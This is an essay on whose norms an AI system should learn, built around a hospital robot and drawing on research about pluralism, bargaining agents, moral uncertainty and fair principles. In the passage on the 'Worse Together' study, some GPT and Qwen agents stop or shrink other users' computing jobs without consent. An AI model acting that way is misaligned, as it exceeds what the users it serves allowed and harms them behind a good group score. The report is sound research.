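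Sorensen and colleagues suggest that distributional pluralism could help to model what drivers on a road might do. In the corridor too, it seems better suited to predicting what people will do than to choosing what the robot does. The robot should expect 40 percent of strangers to keep right, but that doesn't mean the robot should keep right 40 percent of the time.

They also found signs that training chatbots to be helpful and safe reduces distributional pluralism. They measured the distance between models' and people's distributions of answers to opinion surveys, where zero means the distributions are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose after this training from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two LLaMA2 models, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. These models are now old, and the comparison covers only multiple-choice questions.

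Methods designed for pluralism don't always help. On *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, simple prompting covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with several models of particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

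### Two robots with different norms

So far, the other party has been a person, and people will usually step aside for a confused robot, but another robot may not. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study agents trained separately by different owners. These agents can gain by cooperating but disagree about how to share the gain.

In one of their games, two players each choose between two actions and get nothing unless they match. The players could be delivery robots from the east and west wings. If both keep left, east gets 4 and west gets 1. If both keep right, each gets 2. Keeping left gives the higher total, while keeping right is better for the worse-off robot. Choosing by a shared coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each solution follows from a defensible principle, so two reasonable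 engineering teams could train robots that never match. When the payoffs are symmetric, as in the earlier example with two walkers, a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial principle.

Stastny and colleagues used two kinds of learning algorithm to train agents on four games. In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones.

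In the more complex bargaining game, players collect coins on a grid. Always collecting the shared coins together gives the highest total but favours one player, so a standard that penalizes inequality allows the other player to sometimes take a coin alone. The table gives the average scores of separately trained agents, where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

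| One player's standard | Other player: highest total | Other player: less inequality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards caused a failure in one pairing (0.12) but not with the roles reversed (0.92), probably because trouble starts only when the disadvantaged player takes a coin alone and the other player has no standard that permits it. The agents punish what they classify as cheating, which sometimes included behavior that was fair by a different standard.

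An "either" agent checks whether the other player is following a different acceptable standard before punishing that player. If so, the agent chooses a standard again at random. One such agent was enough to raise the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was.

An agent that accepts either standard ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. Each wing therefore has a reason to make its own robot stubborn, but if both do, the robots block each other. Stastny and colleagues also prove that stubbornness brings an agent only limited reward when each norm is an equilibrium. If the west robot always keeps right, the east robot can't get more than 2 by insisting on left, because keeping right together is an equilibrium. In the worst case, each agent treats the other's norm as a betrayal and then tries to minimize the other's reward.

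These experiments used two players, hand-written standards, and agents that knew each other's rewards. Real robots would have to work out whether the other player is following a different norm, cheating, or broken.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The wings could avoid this problem by sharing one robot. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a similar choice with language models, using 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something scarce. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with separate agents for each user, both when the agents could message each other and when they couldn't.

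The scenarios had four settings. Between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Four programmers tried to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. Urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, which had to move routine patients to make room. Groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked trips together. For the first three settings, the table compares the coordinator with teams that could send messages.

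| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

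Group orders and trips were scored on whether they respected one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Messages were essential for sharing the budget. Without them, Opus 5 teams reached only 7 percent of the best value and Sonnet 5 teams only 2 percent. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0 percent, against 69.5 percent with them in matched runs), but they could still read shared patient notes.

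As the budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of individuals. In the group orders, the agent placing the order nearly always received the user's request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it committed to the order. When the request wasn't in view, the order matched it much less often.

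Different remedies worked in different settings. Budget teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a team leader who was told to rank jobs by value. In the software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they all knew the release manager's order of priority. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on whatever they heard raised success to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, both above the coordinator. When the researchers reran failed group orders with Opus 5, 73.1 percent succeeded if checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5 percent when nothing was changed.

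Paliskara and colleagues studied competing requests, not conflicting norms, so their results apply to the corridor only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for choosing a side, where any shared rule helps everybody, whether it comes from a leader or from common instructions. It is weaker at the door, because the researchers had already decided how much each job was worth and which patients were urgent, so they could measure how far a team fell short. A single robot serving both wings would never block itself in the corridor, but someone would still have to tell it whether the older man goes first.

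## Whose norms an agent should serve

If a visitor asks why the robot went through the door ahead of her, the engineers can answer that most of their 100 demonstrators go by order of arrival. That explains the robot's behaviour without justifying it. She may still ask why those 100 people counted and she didn't, and why their habits should decide how a machine treats her. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. The engineers settle "for whom" when they choose whom to record, whatever learning method they use.

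### What people do and what they ought to do

Suppose that 80 of the 100 demonstrators walk through the door ahead of Black people who arrived before them. They expect this of each other, and they frown at anyone who waits. This is a social norm by the usual definitions, and the methods for learning norms would learn it as well as any other. Inverse reinforcement learning would find a reward that makes pushing ahead a good choice. A clustering method would separate the 80 from the other 20, a learner that uses frowns as a signal would classify waiting as an offence, and a majority vote would select the norm by 80 to 20. Better data would not correct this, because the robot would only learn to discriminate more accurately.

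The philosopher David Hume observed in 1739 that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be without a premise that is also about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to machines that learn from behaviour. A recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine, and the paper argues that no amount of further data resolves the ambiguity. This confuses the problem of finding out what people value with the problem of deciding whether they are right. Repeated recordings and other people's reactions can sometimes distinguish conformity from conviction. But even if the engineers knew for certain that all 80 people sincerely believed in pushing ahead, they would not know whether pushing ahead was right.

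Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the argument becomes valid if we add the missing premise that machines ought to have our values, but they reject that premise. Most people cheat a little, and nobody wants a machine to adopt every value that people's behaviour displays. In their example, a robotic wheelchair learned to keep right by watching pedestrians, which worked because those pedestrians behaved well. On a crowded New York street, the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair". Voting doesn't supply the missing premise either. Kim and colleagues point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

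The engineers could discard the 80 recordings. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the robot's norms would then rest on its trainers' principles rather than on observed values. The engineers would therefore have to state and defend their principles, though this is no reason to keep the recordings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists the decisions they face: whose behaviour to include, whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable, and how to identify them.

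Kim and colleagues favour anchoring a machine to values that need no further justification, such as honesty and fairness, and using observation only for facts. One anchor is a consistency test, which an action passes only if the agent can rationally believe that her reasons for it would still hold if everyone who shared them acted the same way. Stealing a watch because it is easy fails, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did it. Jumping a queue because one is in a hurry probably fails too, because soon there would be no queue to jump. But "I go first because I am white and she is Black" can pass, since a whole society can act on that rule, and some have. Other principles must therefore supplement the test. Kim and colleagues include respect for autonomy and maximizing utility, but people disagree about what each requires.

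### Three kinds of disagreement

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, separates moral disagreement from two simpler kinds. If two people dispute whether the older man reached the door before the robot, they disagree about a fact, and the robot should look for evidence. If one walker prefers the left and another prefers the right, neither is mistaken, so the robot should look for a fair compromise.

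Whether age gives someone a claim to go first is harder to classify. Robinson describes three ways a machine can handle a moral disagreement. It can apply a moral principle and largely ignore who believes what. It can also treat people's views as demands and find a compromise between them, or treat those views as evidence about what is right. She argues that the choice among them is best framed in terms of moral risk.

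Voting and fairness rules take the second approach. They suit the choice of a side, but in the door example they treat the view that Black people should wait as one more preference to accommodate. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues more generally that adding up people's views cannot avoid deep normative commitments, since somebody has to decide who votes, on what, and which results to accept.

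### A shared moral grammar

One answer is that people disagree less than they seem to. John Rawls compared morality to grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which suggests that people judge right and wrong by shared principles they can't put into words. The legal scholar John Mikhail developed the comparison into a psychological theory in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Part of his evidence is that some judgements are widely shared but hard to explain. For example, most people accept diverting a runaway train from five people towards one, but not pushing a man into its path.

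If this is right, much of the variation between demonstrators is error, like slips of the tongue. The theorems about like-minded teachers would then apply, and the engineers should pool the recordings and look for the principle behind them. At the door, they might find that everyone wants people to take turns and nobody wants a frail person to suffer, and that the demonstrators differ mainly in how often they notice frailty. The theory is less useful for choosing between the left and right sides of a corridor, because a shared grammar allows different conventions, just as it allows different words for the same thing.

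People can share a mistake, and averaging doesn't remove it. The 80 who push ahead all depart from a fair queue in the same direction. Robinson compares trusting the crowd about morality to trusting it about physics, where a vote would produce a "folk physics" that is often wrong. Dale and Saad discuss a further reason for doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. If natural selection would have given people certain moral feelings whether or not they were correct, having those feelings is weak evidence that they are correct. The feeling that one should favour one's own group is an obvious candidate for this kind of doubt.

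Rawls had a partial reply, because he excluded judgements that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain. Everyone who pushes ahead gains a place in the queue, so by this standard their behaviour is poor evidence, and the engineers would do better to ask people about a door they will never use. Rawls also noted that the comparison with grammar is limited, because people may revise a moral judgement once they see the principle behind it, while speakers don't change how they talk to suit a linguist's theory. This is a good defence of the theory, but it makes the recordings much less important than what people would say on reflection, and somebody has to judge which reflections count.

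### Each norm right for its own group

Relativists hold that no single morality exists for the demonstrators to approximate. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict argued in 1934 that "morality" is a convenient name for the habits that a society approves. If so, the staff of both wings are right by their own wing's standard. The robot should then keep left in one wing and right in the other, and defer to age wherever that is the custom. This view supports methods that sort demonstrators into groups and then choose a policy by person or place. As Robinson notes, some versions of relativism imply that two people from different cultures can both speak truly when they seem to contradict each other, which means they have no disagreement to resolve.

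That account is sensible for deciding which side to keep to, but it works badly for the queue, because the Black nurse whom the 80 push past works in the same hospital. If the right norm is whatever most of the group enforces, she is wrong to object, and so is anyone who tries to reform the group, until the reform succeeds. Gabriel rejects this kind of relativism. He argues that, unless we accept a naive form of it, merely governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to determine how people use AI there. Relativism also gives no guidance in the shared corridor, where the two wings meet and each is right by its own standard.

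More careful relativists have an answer to the first objection. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), the philosopher David Wong argues that more than one morality can be true, but that every morality must serve certain functions, such as making cooperation possible, and some fail to. A relativist can also hold a group to its own deeper commitments. A hospital that promises equal care to all its patients can hardly defend a racist queue as its own custom. But the first reply relies on a requirement that is no longer relative, since every morality must meet it, and the second doesn't apply to a group with no commitment to equality.

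### Disagreement as evidence

Another response is to accept that nobody knows which norm is right and design the agent to account for that uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each moral theory a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct. The credences add up to one and can come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. Each theory also gives every action a score. For each action, the simplest rule multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

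In the queue example, this rule can protect a minority view. Suppose the engineers give a credence of 0.8 to the norm of pushing ahead, under which waiting is a lapse of severity 1, and 0.2 to equal treatment, under which pushing ahead is a wrong of severity 10. The expected severity is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for pushing ahead and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for waiting, so the robot waits.

The result depends on putting both theories on one scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this is always possible. They propose that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They tested two voting schemes based on this idea.

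In Nash voting, each theory has an equal budget of votes to spend over an episode, and a program learns how to spend it to that theory's advantage. In variance voting, the program puts the scores on a common footing and chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where Qᵢ is the action's long-run score under theory i, μᵢ is the average score of the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely the theory's scores typically spread. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

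Suppose the robot is uncertain about the door, with a credence of 0.6 in order of arrival and 0.4 in deference to age.

| Action | Score under order of arrival | Score under deference | Credence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wave the older person ahead | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Hang back | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The scores under both theories have the same average and spread here, so variance voting ranks the actions in the same order as the last column, and the robot hangs back. Multiplying every score under deference by 100 would make a plain weighted sum favour waving, but it would not change the result of variance voting.

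Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting and variance voting on small grid versions of the runaway-trolley problem. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence tended to win outright. The method did not account for how much was at stake in a single decision, and it missed a compromise that ranked first under neither theory. Variance voting accounted for the stakes and found the compromise, but adding an irrelevant option could change its result. When the researchers added a "doomsday" action that would never be chosen under either theory, the decision often changed from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The new action widened the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than the other theory's, which weakened the utilitarian vote on all the other actions.

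Variance voting can also remove the protection the simple rule gave the minority view. If the queue were the robot's only decision, each theory's two scores would become +1 and −1, and the theory with credence 0.8 would win. Equal treatment regains influence only if σᵢ is calculated across many situations and the queue matters unusually much under that theory.

Gabriel objects that such calculations don't solve the political problem. People with different credences would still need a reason to accept the engineers' figures. Taking the credences from a survey instead would treat popularity as probability. If most of the 80 learned to push ahead by copying each other, they provide little more evidence than one person would.

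Robinson answers the worry about acceptance by saying that such a system could give every affected person an equal say, as a compromise would. But the engineers can't do that and also discount people who copy others or stand to gain. Giving everyone an equal say would effectively make the method a vote, and discounting some people would require the engineers to defend their reasons. Dale and Saad still see promise in a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views share influence over the system.

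Methods that consider several possible rewards and preserve the robot's options suit moral uncertainty. They assume that one of the rewards is correct, which makes sense if there is a right answer about who should go first and the nurse and the older man disagree about what it is.

### Principles that people can share

Gabriel thinks searching for the true moral theory is the wrong task. Even if someone found it, reasonable people would still disagree, and a machine built on it would impose one group's values on everyone else. As an alternative, he borrows the idea of an "overlapping consensus" from Rawls's later work. In it, people with different values look for principles to govern one subject, and each may accept those principles for different reasons.

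At the door, the principle might be that anyone who has trouble standing goes first and everyone else goes in order of arrival. Someone who honours age could accept this as respect, a doctor as a way to prevent falls, and someone who believes in queues as a limited exception. The robot would then have to recognize unsteadiness instead of grey hair. In the corridor, people could accept a posted rule and an arrow on the floor without agreeing on which side is better. The racist norm fails because the people it sends to the back have no reason to accept it.

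Gabriel describes three ways to find such principles. One is to start from ideas that have wide support across cultures, such as human rights. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their position in society. Someone who didn't know her race would be unlikely to agree to a queue that ranked people by it. The third is to combine people's views fairly. Gabriel sees more promise in doing this through discussion and voting on principles than by continuously adding up preferences.

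His later work gives more weight to the people an AI system affects. *A matter of principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that two popular targets for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete. The summary on Oxford Talks adds that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people its actions affect, and proposes aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (Gabriel and Franklin) likewise suggests impartial deliberation as a source of principles. On this view, the man at the hospital door, who did not ask for a robot, is still owed a reason he could accept.

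However, Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI ethics may be premature. He cites a survey of 84 documents that used similar words, such as "fairness" and "transparency", but differed on what they meant and how to apply them. Companies and rich countries had written a large share of the documents. Robinson adds that an imaginary agreement can be controversial too, since people may dispute both what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance and why that choice should bind them now.

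The best reply is that the hospital needs agreement only about a door. If people can't agree even on that, the hospital can use voting and fairness rules to settle what remains. The approach also supports writing norms as explicit rules, because people can't endorse or dispute a principle that they can't read. It doesn't support relying on current training methods alone. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that, where people reasonably disagree, neither crowdsourcing, RLHF nor constitutional AI (which trains a model on written principles) gives a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy.

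### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Most methods for learning from demonstrators infer preferences from behaviour and try to satisfy them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support this. Suppose that each person and the machine choose consistently enough for a utility function to represent their preferences, that they all have the same beliefs about the facts, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions.

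*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that preferences are the final goal. It argues that people build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things. It also distinguishes what is good for a person, what she thinks best all things considered, and what a particular question or recording elicits. A man who hurries through the door shows that he wants to get through, but he may still think that a good hospital robot should wait.

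Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning a machine with the standards that suit its social role. They argue that people who rate chatbot answers already do something similar, because they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it. For the corridor, the engineers would ask what makes a good hospital porter. Most people would probably say that a porter doesn't collide with anyone, gives way to the frail and treats everyone alike. Learning a reward is still acceptable for narrow matters where people readily make trade-offs, such as between speed and a smooth ride.

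The standards for a role can be prejudiced too. In a segregated hospital, many people would have said that a good porter served white patients first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the standards must be ones that the people concerned could agree to, and ideally ones that nobody could reasonably reject. This view is close to Gabriel's and raises the same worry about what happens when people don't agree.

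They offer three replies. First, engineers can work out what people would agree to without negotiating every detail. Second, if a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own system. Third, people are more likely to agree on a few norms than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. The second reply doesn't help in a shared corridor, where each wing's robot gets in the other wing's way. The third is the most convincing, because people who disagree about respect for the old can still agree that a robot shouldn't knock them over.

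### Living together without shared values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) go further and doubt that a society needs shared values at all. They criticize the idea that people would converge on one goal if they knew more and thought longer. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they argue that people don't experience their morality as a universal core with local additions. Breaking a local custom can feel just as wrong as breaking a rule that every culture shares. Any morality that pleased everyone would therefore have to be very thin.

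In their view, norms, courts and legislatures hold a society together by settling conflicts among people who still disagree. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting, is often arbitrary and changes over time. Between strangers, it comes from norms, which they define as behaviour encouraged by a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. They would rather have many AI systems that communities can adapt than one system with a single standard.

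This account fits the corridor case well. The robot should learn each wing's customs from people's reactions, and the hospital should have a way to settle complaints when those customs conflict. Leibo and colleagues point out that every decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, and that the losers need to stay engaged. If the hospital chooses keeping left, it could let the people who keep right decide something else, or review the choice after a year.

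But the racist queue is appropriate by this definition, since most people enforce it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that what is appropriate does not neatly match what is morally good. They note that people considered slavery appropriate in its time, and they cite research showing that women are asked, and agree, to do more than their share of unrewarding tasks.

Under the theory, one can still criticize oppressive norms for damaging "collective flourishing", meaning a society that cooperates, adapts and innovates. A queuing norm that humiliates part of the staff probably does damage cooperation. But an oppressive order can be stable for a long time, and its victims don't mainly object that it is inefficient. The theory explains well how norms work, but deciding which ones a robot should refuse to learn requires a separate moral standard.

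### People who never demonstrate

All 100 demonstrators can walk the corridor unaided. Suppose four patients need a handrail that runs along the left wall. These patients never appear in the recordings, so no method can learn from the recordings that a robot on the left is in their way.

Leaving the patients out of the data can change which policy is best. If the 60 left-keepers each gain 1 unit when the robot keeps left instead of right, and the 40 right-keepers each lose 1, keeping left has a net benefit of 20. If each of the four patients also loses 10 units, the total becomes −20, and the robot should keep right. Giving each patient one vote would not be enough, since left would still win by 60 to 44, so a small group with a lot at stake needs more weight than its share of the population.

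Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a decision affects most, because they have more to lose and tend to know more about the harm. In some cases they would give these people a veto. A veto needs limits, or one person who dislikes robots could ban them from the building. A veto seems more defensible for someone who might fall than for someone who finds the robot ugly.

The positions would include the four patients in different ways. Under the veil of ignorance, everyone must consider that they might need the rail. A common-morality theorist would ask what the demonstrators would think if they noticed the patients, while a relativist first has to decide whether the patients belong to the group. For moral uncertainty, a survey of "relevant stakeholders" helps the patients only if someone has counted them as relevant. Robinson sets the issue aside by assuming that we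 already know whom a decision affects and that everyone affected has equal weight. Those assumptions may matter more in practice than the choice of voting rule.

It is better to ask absent people what they want than to guess. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that principles for AI are legitimate only if the people concerned have a recognized right to speak about them, and that including more people also makes mistakes less likely. Patients with advanced dementia may need somebody to speak for them, and future patients can't be consulted yet, though the robot may still be in use when they arrive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model trained on one round of judgements keeps following them as norms change. The hospital would therefore have to consult people again from time to time.

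### Norms to refuse outright

Gabriel argues that AI should have built-in limits against practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even if a society widely supports them. Human rights are only a starting point for setting those limits. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but rule out only a few things, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind covers how a robot should queue, so the hospital needs a more specific test. A reasonable one is whether the people who lose under a norm could accept it without accepting that they matter less than others.

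The racist queue fails this test. Deference to age also sorts people into groups, but it can pass because most people who wait for their elders will eventually be old themselves, and waiting doesn't mark them as inferior. Order of arrival also passes if it makes an exception for people who can't stand for long, so the dispute between these two norms calls for compromise or a fair procedure.

The engineers should exclude a norm that fails before they combine any norms, for example with an explicit rule that race never affects who goes first. If they only gave the norm a low weight, it could still affect the robot's behavior when enough demonstrators followed it or the scale of the rewards changed. Removing race from the robot's inputs would not be enough either. If most of the cleaners are Black and the demonstrators push ahead of cleaners, the robot could learn the same norm from their uniforms.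 The engineers would also have to compare how long people of different races wait.

This list of exclusions reflects the judgement of whoever writes it. Gabriel warns that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. The hospital should publish the list, let people challenge it, and revise it. It should not let the robot revise the list based on people's reactions, because the 80 demonstrators would frown whenever the robot waited its turn.
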